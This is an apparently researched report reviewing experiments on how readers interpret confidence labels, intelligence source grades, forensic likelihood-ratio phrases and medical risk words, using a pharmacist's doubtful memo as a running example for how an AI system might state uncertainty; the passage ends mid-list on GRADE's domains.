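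The CIA and the DIA may not have disagreed. Just Security's *Intelligence Implications of the Shifting Iran Strike Narrative* points out that Iran might need years to rebuild the bombed facilities and still be able to make a weapon without all of them. Readers could therefore infer little about the damage to the buildings, the subject of most of Hegseth's evidence, from "low confidence" in the estimate of delay.

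In the COVID-19 case, a newspaper dropped the label from a dramatic conclusion, and in the Iranian case, officials used it as grounds to reject an unwelcome one. These two cases show that the phrase doesn't prevent either use, but they don't show how common each use is or that the wording caused it. The newspaper had a reason to want a striking headline and the officials were defending a military operation, so they may have acted as they did even though they understood the label. Both cases also became public because they were politically important, so they are a poor guide to how an ordinary reader with nothing at stake would interpret "low confidence", which has to be tested in experiments.

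### Three parts of confidence

Friedman and Zeckhauser argue that "confidence" combines at least three things that a decision-maker should know separately:

- **Reliability of the available evidence:** how far the judgment rests on information about the case, as opposed to what the analyst believed beforehand.
- **Range of reasonable opinion:** how widely sensible people could differ about the right probability.
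- **Responsiveness to new information:** how much the analyst expects the estimate to change with further work, given the time and resources available.

Official guidance tends to list cruder signs of confidence, such as the number of sources. Friedman and Zeckhauser object that one decisive source can be enough, as one credible eyewitness can be in court.

The three parts can support different levels of confidence. Suppose the pharmacist has no memo, only the records of 1,000 earlier batches, 300 of them bad. The pharmacist has no evidence about this particular batch, but there is little room to dispute the 30% chance that it is bad. More records would hardly change that figure, but a purity test as accurate as the earlier example's would raise it to 79% or lower it to about 5%. Neither "high confidence" nor "low confidence" describes this well, and the most useful fact for the pharmacist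 is that a test would probably settle whether the batch is bad.

Friedman and Zeckhauser tested whether decision-makers respond to these distinctions by giving 223 national security officials at the National War College three scenarios: a hostage rescue, a drone strike and restrictions on air travel. Each scenario included a probability, which varied by 15 percentage points between versions, and one sentence covering all three parts of confidence. In the hostage scenario, for example, the stated chance that the hostages were in a compound was 60% or 75%. The confidence sentence described whether the analysts had little or much reliable evidence, whether they disagreed, and whether further investigation could substantially change their view.

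The probability and each part of confidence affected at least two of the officials' four ratings. Support for action rose with the probability, with agreement among the analysts and with an estimate that was unlikely to change. The effect of reliable evidence on support narrowly missed the usual standard of statistical significance. The prospect of a changed estimate mattered most for willingness to wait, which the officials rated from 1 to 7:

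| | Estimate could change | Estimate unlikely to change |
|---|---|---|
| Analysts disagree significantly | 5.32 | 5.01 |
| Analysts disagree little | 5.19 | 4.31 |

Officials were clearly less willing to wait only when the analysts both largely agreed and expected to learn little more. This partly makes sense, because waiting is worthwhile only if it may produce useful information. It is less obvious why disagreement among analysts should justify a delay that won't resolve it, though an official might hope to hear the arguments.

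In a second experiment, 1,000 people recruited online made political forecasts. For each one they gave a probability, then rated how far they agreed that they could defend it with reliable information, that reasonable people could give a different answer, and that further study could change their own. They gave all three parts of confidence the same rating only 17% of the time. The pattern of ratings also depended on the question. For Hillary Clinton's chances in the 2016 presidential election, people tended to say that they had good evidence and wouldn't change their minds, but that others could reasonably disagree. Forecasters with no special training could therefore tell the three parts apart, at least when the survey described each one in plain words.

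### What readers do with the label

Readers do much worse when they get only a level of confidence. *Communicating uncertainty in national security intelligence* (Irwin and Mandel, 2022) reports two experiments, with 481 and 624 people, on how readers interpret probability and confidence terms. The first included 41 intelligence analysts. Confidence terms affected the position of the range readers inferred more than its width, whereas they would have changed only the width if readers had kept confidence separate from probability. Analysts and lay people both made this mistake, which suggests that professional experience isn't enough to prevent it.

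A charitable explanation is that readers may take the stated probability to be what the evidence would imply if it were sound, and treat low confidence as a reason to discount it. The pharmacist would be right to do that with a figure of 79%, which assumes that the memo is genuine and falls to 55% once doubt about the memo is included. But if the writer's figure is already 55%, a reader who lowers it again counts the same doubt twice. Readers can't tell from "likely, with low confidence" whether the probability already includes the doubt.

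Participants also had difficulty with probability words alone. About a quarter of the analysts and more than half of the other participants gave incoherent numbers for "likely" and "unlikely" when other tasks separated the questions about their best estimate and its limits. Some of the apparent confusion about confidence may therefore be inconsistency that would appear in answers to any repeated numerical question.

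In *Probability and confidence* (Duke, 2023), numeric ranges helped participants understand probability phrases but not confidence levels. Participants read about three overseas military operations, estimated the probabilities that the analysts meant, and said whether they would approve or delay each operation. Some saw only probability and confidence phrases. Others also had a table of probability ranges, a table whose ranges changed with the confidence level, or a range of this second kind printed in the text. Even when low confidence came with a different range, participants didn't correctly adjust the precision of their own estimates.

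In the third experiment, with 510 people, Duke added an explanation of where the analyst's uncertainty came from, which brought approval of the operations more closely into line with the confidence level. The directive already calls for such explanations, but this result gives them only limited support, because the improvement was in decisions and people can reach a suitable decision without understanding the label.

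### A forecast with a confidence rating

People may find confidence easier to use when they can see the whole range of possible outcomes. Padilla, Powell and colleagues (2021), in *Uncertain About Uncertainty*, asked 90 people online to decide which nights to send blankets to alpaca farmers in Peru. Each forecast was a chart of 20 dots, each standing for a 5% chance of a particular overnight low. Sending blankets cost $1,000 from a virtual budget, and failing to send them on a night when the temperature fell below 32°F cost $6,000, so the best policy was to send them whenever the chance of freezing was above one in six. With these charts, that meant whenever the average forecast was below about 33.9°F.

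Participants first saw 12 forecasts with no confidence rating, then 36 labeled with the forecasters' confidence, which was high, medium or low. The instructions explained that confidence could be low because scientists hadn't made forecasts for that remote area before and lacked some of the information they needed. With no rating, people took more risk than was optimal. They became more cautious as stated confidence fell, and at low confidence they were more cautious than the charts alone justified.

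Some extra caution was reasonable. If low confidence means that the true spread of temperatures is wider than the chart shows, blankets become worth sending on warmer nights. Widening the spread by half, from a standard deviation of 2°F to 3°F, would raise the best switching point by about 1°F. The rating included no figure for this, so each participant had to guess how much wider the spread should be. About half of the participants moved their switching point by 1°F or less between the unrated and low-confidence forecasts, while 17 moved it by more than 2°F. The verbal confidence rating thus produced the same kind of disagreement between readers as a verbal probability does.

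A second experiment with another 90 people varied the spread of the dots as well. Both the spread and the confidence rating affected decisions, but the spread mattered more. Against the overall trend, 32% to 41% of participants at each spread took more risk with a low-confidence forecast than with an unrated one. People trusted forecasts less when the stated confidence was lower, but the spread of the dots had almost no effect on trust.

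Padilla and colleagues recommend giving a confidence rating alongside the numbers whenever possible. The comparison between high-, medium- and low-confidence forecasts supports this recommendation, because those forecasts came in random order. The comparison with unrated forecasts is weaker evidence, because these always came first and people may have grown more cautious with practice. The experiment also can't show whether participants distinguished likelihood from confidence, since they would send blankets sooner whether they took "low confidence" to mean a wider range of temperatures or a colder night.

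### Whether the two can be kept apart

The same difficulty limits the evidence from the War College. Officials who read that the analysts had "little" reliable evidence may have been less supportive of a rescue because they lowered the 75% estimate. Friedman and Zeckhauser measured what the officials would do, but didn't ask what probability they now believed. A changeable estimate affected the officials' willingness to wait about twice as much as it affected their other ratings, which a simple discount on the probability wouldn't easily explain. This is the best sign that they treated confidence as distinct from probability.

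The experiments together suggest that people can use the ideas behind confidence when a writer spells them out, but often can't recover them from "low" or "high". This is an inference from separate studies, because none of them compared readers given only the label with readers given Friedman and Zeckhauser's three statements. It fits Duke's third experiment, in which readers always had the label and did better when they also had the reason for it.

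Everyday English makes the label harder to understand, because "I have little confidence that the train will be on time" means that the train will probably be late. A pharmacist who reads an AI system's statement "I have low confidence that the batch is bad" may therefore conclude that the batch is probably good, when the intended meaning was that the batch is slightly more likely to be bad than not and that the evidence is thin. The directive's rule about separate sentences would remove this construction, but it wouldn't help a reader who sees "Confidence: low" beside the answer and takes it for the probability that the answer is right.

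An AI system can avoid the word and say what would change its estimate. For the memo, it could write: "I put the chance of a bad batch at about 55%, allowing for the possibility that the memo is forged. I would raise that to about 80% if the laboratory confirmed that it sent the memo, and lower it to about 30% if the memo turned out to be a forgery." The pharmacist can then see that the figure already includes the doubt, where the doubt comes from and how much a phone call could change the estimate. Duke's third experiment supports giving the source of the doubt, but it didn't test whether readers benefit from seeing how far the estimate could move.

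## Experiments on scales that grade sources and evidence

A confidence level describes how well founded an analyst's own judgment is. Intelligence services also grade the raw reports that analysts work from, and forensic scientists grade the evidence they take to court. Both use their scales to express doubt about the evidence itself, as an AI system has to when someone gives it a questionable memo.

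### A letter and a number

British naval intelligence devised the best known of these scales, the Admiralty Code, during the Second World War, and NATO still uses it. An officer gives each report a letter for source reliability (how far the service can generally trust the source) and a number for information credibility (how likely the particular report is to be true).

| Letter | Source reliability | Number | Information credibility |
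|---|---|---|---|
| A | Completely reliable | 1 | Completely credible |
| B | Usually reliable | 2 | Probably true |
| C | Fairly reliable | 3 | Possibly true |
| D | Not usually reliable | 4 | Doubtful |
| E | Unreliable | 5 | Improbable |
| F | Reliability cannot be judged | 6 | Truth cannot be judged |

Older versions word grade 1 as "confirmed by other sources", which means something slightly different, because several sources can confirm one another and all be wrong.

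The letter depends mainly on the source's record. *A Dynamic Logic for Information Evaluation in Intelligence* (2024) explains that an F is for a source that is new to the officer or has supplied nothing relevant before. An F is easy to mistake for the lowest grade. *Confidence Assertions in Cyber-Security for an Information-Sharing Environment* (2021) reproduces a version of the scale with a note warning that an F doesn't necessarily mean the source is untrustworthy.

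Suppose the pharmacist's memo came from an address that the hospital had never dealt with, so the source gets an F. The pharmacist can still use the memo and the plant's past record to estimate a 55% chance of a bad batch. "Possibly true" seems the nearest label, so the grade is F3. Now suppose the laboratory confirms that it sent the memo, and its results have usually been right. The letter becomes B, and the chance of a bad batch rises to 79%, so the number becomes 2. The confirmation has changed both the letter and the number, although officers are supposed to assign them independently.

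A single letter grade also covers problems that call for different checks. In the cyber-security version, a C means "doubt of authenticity, trustworthiness, or competency" in a source that has provided valid information before. A pharmacist who saw a C would not know whether to suspect a forged letterhead, a dishonest sender or a careless sender.

### What 37 captains understood by the grades

In *Subjective Interpretation of Reliability and Accuracy Scales for Evaluating Military Intelligence*, Samet (1975) tested the code on 37 US Army captains who had nearly finished a course for intelligence officers. They did the same exercises twice, two weeks apart. Another 12 officers attended both sessions, but Samet excluded them because some of their answers were incoherent, so the results probably make the code look slightly better than it is.

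In one exercise, the captains saw half of a grade and estimated how likely each possible other half was. Ten treated the letter and number as independent, as the Army's manual required. The other 27 expected the halves to match, so that a report from a C source would most often carry a 3. Two-thirds of the captains said afterwards that they couldn't truly make the two judgments independently.

Samet thought their expectation reasonable. When an officer knows only who sent a report, the sender's record is the best guide to whether it is true. Officers in the field evidently worked the same way. In an Army exercise that Baker, McKendry and Mace had studied earlier, 87% of the grades were matching pairs such as A1 or C3. B2 alone made up 74%, so the code, which has 36 possible grades, was of little use to readers in telling reports apart.

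The captains also estimated the probability that a camp would be attacked, given a report with each combination of grades. Samet left out F and 6, which don't stand for any level of trust. The average answers were:

| Information credibility | A source | B | C | D | E |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 96% | 92% | 87% | 81% | 75% |
| 2 | 86% | 81% | 74% | 64% | 56% |
| 3 | 74% | 67% | 60% | 48% | 40% |
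| 4 | 55% | 48% | 42% | 32% | 24% |
| 5 | 38% | 31% | 25% | 19% | 14% |

These averages fall smoothly in both directions, and the captains largely agreed on the order of the 25 grades. The average rank correlation between two captains was 0.89, where 1 would mean identical orders. They agreed much less on the percentages. When Samet presented each label separately, answers ranged from 40% to 80% for both "fairly reliable" and "possibly true". The code therefore has the same weakness as ordinary probability words, as one would expect, since its letters and numbers only abbreviate phrases, including one with the word "possibly", which people interpret differently.

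Samet concluded that each captain answered consistently from one session to the next. That seems right for the pattern of the answers but less so for their level, because his analysis of variance implies that a captain's average over the 25 grades typically rose or fell by about 12 percentage points in the two weeks between sessions.

Captains were also inconsistent between exercises. In one, they chose which of two camps was more likely to be attacked, for example when the report about one camp was graded A3 and the report about the other C1. A captain who chose the A3 camp should also have given A3 the higher probability. *The effect of source reliability and information credibility on judgments of information* (Kelly, Budescu and colleagues, 2025) reports that in a third of cases Samet's participants gave the two grades equal probabilities or reversed the order. Equal probabilities may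 only mean that the two grades seemed very close, so a third is an upper limit on real contradictions.

### Grades that point in different directions

An A5 is an improbable report from an excellent source, and an E1 is a well-confirmed report from a bad one. Mandel, Irwin and colleagues (2023), in *Meta-informational cue inconsistency and judgment of information accuracy*, examined whether analysts find such mixed grades harder to interpret. Across two experiments, 57 analysts judged how likely information with a given grade was to be accurate, and later judged some of the same grades again. Their two answers agreed better for grades whose two ratings matched, such as A1 and E5, than for A5 and E1.

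Three of the four researchers then joined Kelly to repeat the test on a larger scale, with 74 Canadian and British analysts and 175 members of the public. Each participant rated six grades for accuracy, informativeness, trustworthiness and likelihood of use, on sliders from 0 to 100, and gave all but the trustworthiness ratings twice. The original finding did not hold up. The researchers had originally measured disagreement with a score that tends to be lower when both answers are extreme, as they usually are for A1 and E5. On a new score that mildly penalises extreme answers, the analysts were least consistent on matching grades and most consistent on partly mixed ones such as A3, with a difference of 0.65 standard deviations between the two. Kelly and colleagues also applied the new score to the 2023 data and found the same order, with an average error of 0.30 for matching grades, 0.23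 for fully mixed ones and 0.20 for partly mixed ones.

Neither score is neutral, so comparing A1 with A5 can't settle the matter. Comparing mixed grades with C3 is fairer, because C3 is a matching grade that also draws middling answers. In the 2023 data, the error was 0.16 for C3, 0.21 for A5 and 0.24 for E1, and only the difference between C3 and E1 was statistically significant. In the 2025 experiments, both analysts and the public were less consistent on A5 and E1 than on the partly mixed grades, by about a quarter of a standard deviation. The new score can't easily explain this, because the partly mixed grades presumably drew more extreme answers. Mixed grades are therefore probably somewhat harder to read consistently, but the effect is small and the evidence is thin.

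### Which half of the grade counts for more

The studies disagree about whether readers give more weight to the letter or the number. Samet's captains clearly favoured the number. Choosing between two camps, they picked the one whose report had the better number 72% of the time in the first session and 78% in the second. On average, a report lost 15 percentage points for one step down the credibility scale and 7 for one step down the reliability scale.

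In the 2025 experiments, by contrast, Mandel and colleagues found that the letter and the number in a grade had almost equal effects. Among analysts, generalised eta squared, a measure of effect size that runs from 0 to 1, was 0.51 for the letter and 0.48 for the number. Among the public, it was 0.27 and 0.26. Analysts rated E1 as more likely to be accurate than A5, by 0.27 standard deviations, but the public did not. Neither group rated the grades differently in other pairs of this kind.

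The wording of the question probably explains part of the disagreement. When Kelly and colleagues asked how trustworthy the information was, the letter counted for more, even though they had not asked about the source. Samet asked his captains whether an attack would happen and gave them a concrete report, whereas the later participants saw only grades. An AI system that calls a memo "untrustworthy" may therefore lead the pharmacist to focus on who sent it, even if the problem is the test.

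The code is also unclear about what the number includes. As Samet describes the Army's manual, it defined the number as the probability that the report was true "in light of all other available information". If that information includes the source's record, the letter adds nothing and a sensible reader will ignore it. Otherwise, the reader has to combine the letter and the number. Readers who weight them differently may have understood the number differently, and anyone who marks down an F3 because of the F may be counting the same doubt twice.

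### A single number instead

Samet proposed replacing the pair of ratings with one number, the probability that the report is true, based on everything known about it, including the source's record. Intelligence services would still keep that record to manage their sources. The captains in his study favoured a single scale by 21 to 16. The later experiments also offer some support for the idea, because the accuracy rating was the only one that consistently predicted whether participants would use the information.

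He warned that officers' numbers might not be well calibrated. The proposal also discards information that the pharmacist needs. 55% is the right probability for a bad batch, but that number alone doesn't show that the memo may be forged, so the pharmacist has no reason to ring the laboratory. Reporting two probabilities, 55% that the batch is bad and 50% that the memo is genuine, would keep that information. Unlike F and 3, these probabilities measure separate things, and the reader doesn't have to use one to discount the other.

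Kelly and colleagues describe another proposal, a grid by Icard that keeps two dimensions but changes them. The source is honest, imprecise or dishonest, and the content is true, indeterminate or false, with a description for each of the nine combinations. This would at least distinguish a careless laboratory from a forger. Kelly and colleagues suggest comparing the grid with the Admiralty Code in future studies.

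### Phrases for the strength of evidence

Forensic scientists avoid the question of whether a claim is true, which they leave to the court, and grade only what their evidence contributes. The measure they use is the likelihood ratio, or how many times more probable the evidence is if the claim is true than if it is false. Many experts can't calculate the ratio exactly, or doubt that a jury would understand it, so professional bodies have published scales that turn ranges of ratios into phrases. Morrison, Bali and colleagues (2025), in *What is the best way to present likelihood ratios?*, give two versions based on a European guideline:

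| Likelihood ratio | As support for a claim over its rival | As a comparison of probabilities |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 to 2 | No support for either | Approximately equally probable |
| 2 to 10 | Weak support | Slightly more probable |
| 10 to 100 | Moderate support | More probable |
| 100 to 1,000 | Moderately strong support | Appreciably more probable |
| 1,000 to 10,000 | Strong support | Much more probable |
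| 10,000 to 1 million | Very strong support | Far more probable |
| Over 1 million | Extremely strong support | Exceedingly more probable |

The phrases in the right-hand column describe the evidence, as in "this shoeprint is slightly more probable if the suspect left it than if someone else did". If the evidence favours the rival claim, the expert swaps the two claims and uses the same phrases.

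Suppose a burglar left a shoeprint, and before examining it the police have 1,000 equally plausible suspects. The odds that any one of them is the burglar are 1 to 999. An examiner compares the print with one suspect's shoe and arrives at a ratio of 450, which is "moderately strong support" for the claim that this shoe made the print. If the burglar certainly left the print and nobody else could have worn the shoe, the odds that this suspect is the burglar rise to 450 to 999, a probability of 31%, so the suspect is still probably innocent despite the good evidence.

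The pharmacist's memo has a ratio of 2.8, which counts as "weak support" for a bad batch on the scale. Yet it raises the probability of a bad batch from 30% to 55%, because a bad batch was already fairly likely. Even if the memo were certainly genuine, its ratio of 9 would still count as weak, though it would raise the probability to 79%. Any evidence in the "weak" band would raise the probability from 30% to between 46% and 81%. A phrase from this scale can't replace a statement of how likely the claim is, and someone who reads "weak support" as "probably not" will make a serious mistake.

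### Weak support read as evidence against

Martire, Kemp and colleagues (2013), in *The expression and interpretation of uncertain forensic science evidence*, gave 494 people a summary of a theft trial in which an expert testified for the prosecution. The expert gave the strength of the evidence either as a ratio (4.5, 450 or 495,000) or as the corresponding phrase ("weak or limited", "moderately strong" or "very strong"). According to NASW's *Helping jurors understand forensic reports*, an account for general readers, people who saw the ratio of 4.5 thought the defendant slightly more likely to be guilty than before. Someone who starts with a 50% belief in guilt and takes that ratio at face value should move to 82%. People who read "weak or limited" thought the defendant less likely to be guilty than before.

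Martire and colleagues call this the weak evidence effect. In a second experiment, with 411 people, they added evidence in the defendant's favour. Weak support for guilt again lowered belief in guilt, but weak support for innocence didn't raise belief in guilt. They suggest that the effect depends on what people expect. Jurors may expect strong evidence from the prosecution but less from the defence, which has less to prove, so weak evidence for innocence may not disappoint them.

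Barnett and colleagues found support for this explanation outside the courtroom. In their experiment, weak evidence backfired among the 485 participants (67% of the sample) who expected the speaker to show the strongest evidence available. It can be reasonable to infer from weak evidence that a speaker has nothing better. If a prosecutor chose the best of ten exhibits and it offers only weak support, the other nine are probably worse. But the inference is mistaken when applied to an expert who reports the result of one test, whatever it is.

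The wording may contribute. "Weak" draws attention to what the evidence lacks, much as "unlikely" draws attention to an event not happening. People might also say "weak support" to be polite about a bad argument.

In 2014 Martire's group ran a further mock trial with 404 people, in which the evidence was either weak or strong and came in one of four formats. The review by Morrison and colleagues gives the share of participants in each format who took weak evidence the wrong way:

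| Format | Share who read weak support as evidence against |
|---|---|
| Phrase alone | 64% |
| Mark on an unnumbered line from one claim to the other | 38% |
| Phrase with the full scale of phrases and ratios | 32% |
| Ratio alone | 13% |

Printing the full scale halved the errors, perhaps because readers could see that "weak support" was still on the side of guilt. The number worked best, though 13% of participants still misread it. Some of them may not have been paying attention, which is common in online experiments. If so, a similar share of participants would have made careless errors in every format, and the phrase alone would have misled about half of the participants.

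The effect has appeared repeatedly, but the same group of researchers ran all three of these trial experiments and used the phrase "weak or limited support" in each. None of the other studies in the review used the weakest phrase, so they can't show whether the effect replicates. Two of them, from 2021 and 2025, found small numbers of reversed answers to evidence of moderate or greater strength, in every format tested. None of the 17 papers reviewed tested phrases like "slightly more probable". Such phrases might avoid the effect because they state which way the evidence points and don't contain the word "weak", but this is a guess.

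Readers who regard an AI system as impartial have less reason than they would with a prosecutor to think that it is holding back or has run out of better evidence when it comments on a memo. The trial experiments can't show whether that protects them from misreading its comments. Either way, stating the direction and size of the change is an easy way to reduce the risk. "The memo is weak evidence that the batch is bad" is easy to misread, while "the memo raises the chance of a bad batch from about 30% to about 55%" is much harder to misread.

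### Stronger evidence

When experts state the strength of evidence as a number, readers are less likely to mistake weak evidence for one side as evidence for the other, but they may still give strong evidence too little weight. Researchers measure that weight by asking participants for the odds of guilt before and after the testimony, then dividing the later odds by the earlier ones. Someone who goes from even odds to 9 to 1 has treated the evidence as having a ratio of 9. Across the studies that Morrison and colleagues reviewed, people almost always gave evidence far less weight than its stated ratio. When the expert's ratio was a million, the median participant often treated it as less than ten. The result was the same whether the expert used numbers, phrases or match probabilities (such as "one person in 100 would match by chance").

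Part of the discount is sensible. If a juror thinks there is one chance in ten that the laboratory would wrongly report a match for an innocent person, the report can't be worth more than a ratio of about ten, however rare the DNA profile. A possible forgery limits the weight of the pharmacist's memo in the same way. In the 2025 study, people who thought better of the expert's testimony gave it more weight. In *Lay understanding of forensic statistics* (2015), Thompson and Newman told 541 people about either a DNA match or a shoeprint. Participants gave DNA more weight even when the stated numbers were identical.

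But other results look more like confusion. Participants generally distinguished strong evidence from weak, but perhaps only as two classes. In one experiment with five ratios, people reacted about equally to 5 and 55, and about equally to 550, 5,500 and 550,000. Morrison and colleagues suspect a threshold somewhere between 100 and 450. Explaining the ratio hardly helped. In the 2025 study, after the researchers set aside people whose answers could have been right by accident, 7 of 232 people who watched an explanation revised their odds correctly, compared with 2 of 272 who didn't watch one.

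Thompson and Newman's participants also came much closer to the correct figure for DNA when they ticked one of 17 boxes, running from "impossible" to "certain" in steps of ten, than when they wrote down their own odds. Morrison and colleagues doubt that the boxes improved anyone's understanding, because people may have picked a position near the top without much regard to the number printed there.

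Phrases appeared to have one advantage, which was that they led fewer people into the prosecutor's fallacy of mistaking the ratio for the odds of guilt. Thompson and Newman asked participants whether two statements that commit the fallacy were correct. Among people who had seen a ratio, 86% accepted at least one of the statements, compared with 78% of those who had seen a match probability and 26% of those who had seen a phrase. However, the false statements resembled the numerical testimony, so people may have accepted them because they looked familiar. In a similar test in 2021, the phrase did no better than the match probability, with 84% of people fooled after seeing the phrase and 74% after seeing the match probability. When researchers instead inferred the fallacy from people's own estimates, as in the 2025 study, no more than 17% committed it.

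Morrison and colleagues conclude that the research doesn't yet show which format is best. They still recommend that future studies concentrate on numerical ratios, because phrases such as "moderate support" mean only the ranges that a committee assigned to them. A forensic expert has to leave the prior odds to the jury, but an AI system can often estimate them from the plant's records, multiply them by the ratio and report the resulting probability. This is simpler for the pharmacist, who avoids the step that nearly everyone in these experiments got wrong. The system should still give the 30% prior probability it started from, so that a pharmacist with better information can correct it.

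### Describing the source in prose

Under ODNI's Directive 203, American analysts should describe what affects the quality and credibility of their sources, which they can do without a scale. These factors include how old the information is, whether the source had access to the facts, what motives or biases the source may have, and whether someone may be trying to deceive the analyst. The directive also strongly encourages "source summary statements", which assess the strengths and weaknesses of all the sources together and explain which ones matter most to the main judgments.

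For the batch of medicine, such a statement might read: "This estimate depends mainly on one memo, which came from an address the hospital has not dealt with before. The plant's past records are reliable but don't cover this batch." This gives the pharmacist much more information than an F3. It identifies the weak point, which the pharmacist can check, and separates doubt about the sender from doubt about the test. It also shows how much the conclusion depends on the doubtful item, which neither a letter for the source nor a likelihood ratio for a single exhibit can do when there are several pieces of evidence.

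Prose descriptions have drawbacks too. Two analysts can describe the same source quite differently, and an officer who needs to rank hundreds of field reports by reliability can't easily do so from paragraphs. A description can also be as vague as a hedge. "A source with limited access" might mean someone who heard the news second-hand or someone who was in the next room. And since readers tend to give a narrative more weight than the probability beside it, a vivid list of a memo's faults could make them doubt its claim more than the faults justify.

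Little is known about how well readers understand these statements. Samet tested only grades, as did Kelly and colleagues, and Morrison and colleagues reviewed only studies that presented numerical ratios, sometimes alongside phrases. The closest evidence is Duke's third experiment, in which explaining the analyst's uncertainty helped readers who already had a confidence label. That result supports adding a description to a grade or number more than it supports using a description alone.

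## Clinical trials of words for risk and for quality of evidence

Medical researchers test wording in randomized trials, giving different groups of readers different versions of the same text. Many of these trials test words that describe the share of patients who will get a side effect. Fewer test statements about the quality of the research behind a claim, which are closer to what an AI system writes about a doubtful memo.

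### European words for side effects

In 1998 a European Commission guideline for drug leaflets gave five terms fixed meanings. "Common", for example, meant that a side effect occurs in at least 1% but fewer than 10% of patients. The list resembles the intelligence services' translation tables, but its terms describe how often something happens.

Two reviews show how far readers' estimates are from these bands. *Words or numbers?* (Büchter, Fechtelpeter and colleagues, 2014) combined ten randomised trials in which some readers saw the word and others saw a number. *Imprecision and Preferences in Interpretation of Verbal Probabilities in Health* (Andreadis, Chan and colleagues, 2021) reviewed 33 studies of lay readers, including several of the same trials.

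| Term | Official meaning | Average estimate (Andreadis and colleagues) | Points added when a word replaced a number (Büchter and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Very common | 10% or more | 60% | 32 |
| Common | 1% to under 10% | 59% | 35 |
| Uncommon | 0.1% to under 1% | 18% | 11 |
| Rare | 0.01% to under 0.1% | 10% | 10 |
| Very rare | under 0.01% | – | – |

One of the ten trials involved 120 patients taking statins, which lower cholesterol. Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Regulatory Interventions for Package Inserts and Patient Medication Information*, report that patients who read that a side effect was "common" estimated its chance at 34.2% on average, while those who saw the equivalent number estimated 8.1%. For a "rare" side effect, the averages were 18.0% and 2.1%. The 18.0% average is 180 times the top of the official range for "rare".

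The number group's 2.1% was also far too high, perhaps partly because people like to answer in whole percentages, which leaves nothing between 0% and 1%. In the other trials that reported accuracy, only 9% to 50% of the people who had just read a figure gave it correctly.

Individual answers in Andreadis and colleagues' review ranged from 0% to 80% for "rare" and from 10% to 100% for "common". Only four studies reported such extremes, and a single careless answer can produce one. Study averages are more informative, but they also varied widely, from 7% to 21% for "rare" and from 34% to 71% for "common".

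A survey of 1,003 English adults, described by Yang and colleagues, suggests that readers understand that a "common" side effect is more likely than a "rare" one. In the survey, 45% thought a "common" side effect likely or very likely, compared with 6% for a "rare" one. The figures were 52% for "very common", 8% for "uncommon" and 4% for "very rare", so people seem to have sorted the five terms into two classes. Andreadis and colleagues conclude that a patient may not realise that a "common" outcome is more likely than a "rare" one, but the overlap between different people's estimates doesn't establish this, because someone who puts "rare" at 40% may put "common" at 80%.

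Patients understand probability words much as other people do. In the same review, "likely" averaged 72% and "unlikely" 18%, each within about a point of the averages in Kucharski's quiz. But the Commission gave everyday words official meanings far from their ordinary ones. About four in five of the English adults took a mild "common" side effect to affect more than one person in ten, which is the official meaning of "very common". Choosing better words may not help much. Büchter and colleagues cite a study of general-practice patients in which even "almost never" averaged 9.9%, so there may be no ordinary word for a risk of one in 5,000.

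The reviewed studies also complicate the severity effect, because readers gave lower estimates for worse outcomes. On average, they took "common" to mean 43% for severe side effects and 50% for mild ones, and "rare" to mean 10% for severe and 14% for mild. Both differences are small, and the one for "rare" could easily be due to chance. Readers may assume that regulators wouldn't approve a drug that often did serious harm.

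### What the words did to decisions

Overestimating the risk of a side effect does harm if it puts people off a drug they need. In the trials that Büchter and colleagues combined, readers rated how likely they were to take the drug, or keep taking it, on a six-point scale. Those who saw numbers gave ratings 1.45 points higher for "very common" side effects, 0.90 higher for "common" ones and 0.39 higher for "rare" ones. They were also more satisfied with the information.

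The words had exaggerated the risk, so the more willing readers were also better informed. Greater willingness isn't the aim, though, because if a leaflet's wording led people to underestimate a danger, accurate numbers should make them less willing.

Readers can also misunderstand risks given as numbers. In 1995, media reports and letters to British doctors warned that a newer type of contraceptive pill raised the risk of blood clots by 100%. The figure was accurate but didn't show how small the original risk was. Doubling it meant about 1.4 extra cases per 10,000 women. Many women stopped taking the pill, and unwanted pregnancies and abortions followed.

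Wording may even affect the symptoms people notice. *A systematic review of factors associated with side‐effect expectations from medical interventions* (Smith, Webster and Rubin, 2020) found that words such as "common" led people to expect more side effects than percentages did, and people who expect side effects tend to report more of them later. In a trial that Yang and colleagues describe, 54.5% of people who read a standard, negatively framed warning blamed a placebo tablet for symptoms, compared with 39.2% of those who read a positively framed version. This trial compared two framings rather than words with numbers, but it is one of the few that measured more than what people believed or intended.

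In Büchter and colleagues' ten trials, most participants other than the statin patients were only imagining that they were ill. All ten trials came from two British research groups and measured reactions straight after reading. *A systematic review of risk communication in clinical trials* (Coyle and Gillies, 2020) covered seven studies, all of which asked people about joining a hypothetical trial. People with a real illness might read more carefully, or fear might make them overestimate risk even more. Yang and colleagues searched for studies up to July 2026 and found none that directly showed a fall in medication errors or in harm from drugs.

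### Words and numbers together

The word still raises readers' estimates of risk when it appears beside the number. In one of the trials in Yang and colleagues' review, 339 people read about paclitaxel, a chemotherapy drug. Average estimates were higher for every side effect when the European word accompanied the numerical band, and four of the differences were statistically significant. Whether the text used "may affect" or "will affect" made no material difference.

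The European words seem to work better with their ranges than alone. Coyle and Gillies describe an experiment by Berry and Hochhauser in which one group read only the words and another read them with their ranges. The title of the original paper, "Verbal labels can triple perceived risk in clinical trials", gives the main result.

In Mandel and Irwin's experiment with the NATO table, adding the word to its range did no harm. The result probably differed because NATO's 60–90% for "likely" matches ordinary usage, whereas "common (1–10%)" pairs a word with a number that contradicts it. A writer who wants to keep a word should therefore choose one that most readers would use for that number, and give the number alone if there is no such word.

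Exact figures also did better than ranges in a trial with 134 people, at least for the overall estimate and for two of the four side effects of tamoxifen, a breast cancer drug. If a pharmacist asks how often the plant's batches fail, "about 3 in every 100" would be a better answer than "1–10%", and either would be much better than "commonly".

In 10 of the 12 samples that Andreadis and colleagues found, most people preferred numbers, either alone or with words. But doctors often don't give them. In one survey, family doctors used figures or graphs in only 27% of the visits in which they discussed the risk of heart disease.

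### GRADE's words for certainty

A percentage for a side effect may come from one small study or from twenty large ones. To express that difference, many medical reviewers use GRADE (Grading of Recommendations Assessment, Development and Evaluation), a system for rating the quality of evidence for each outcome separately. Reviewers can therefore be sure that a drug lowers blood pressure but unsure whether it prevents strokes.

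Schünemann, Higgins and colleagues (2024), in *Completing ‘Summary of findings’ tables and grading the certainty of the evidence*, list five domains that determine the rating. Four of them have counterparts in the pharmacist's case:

- **Risk of bias:** the study's design or conduct may have distorted the result, as a faulty instrument would distort a purity test.
- **Imprecision:** there were too few patients, or too few tablets.
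- **Indirectness:** the research studied different people or outcomes, as a test of a neighbouring batch would.
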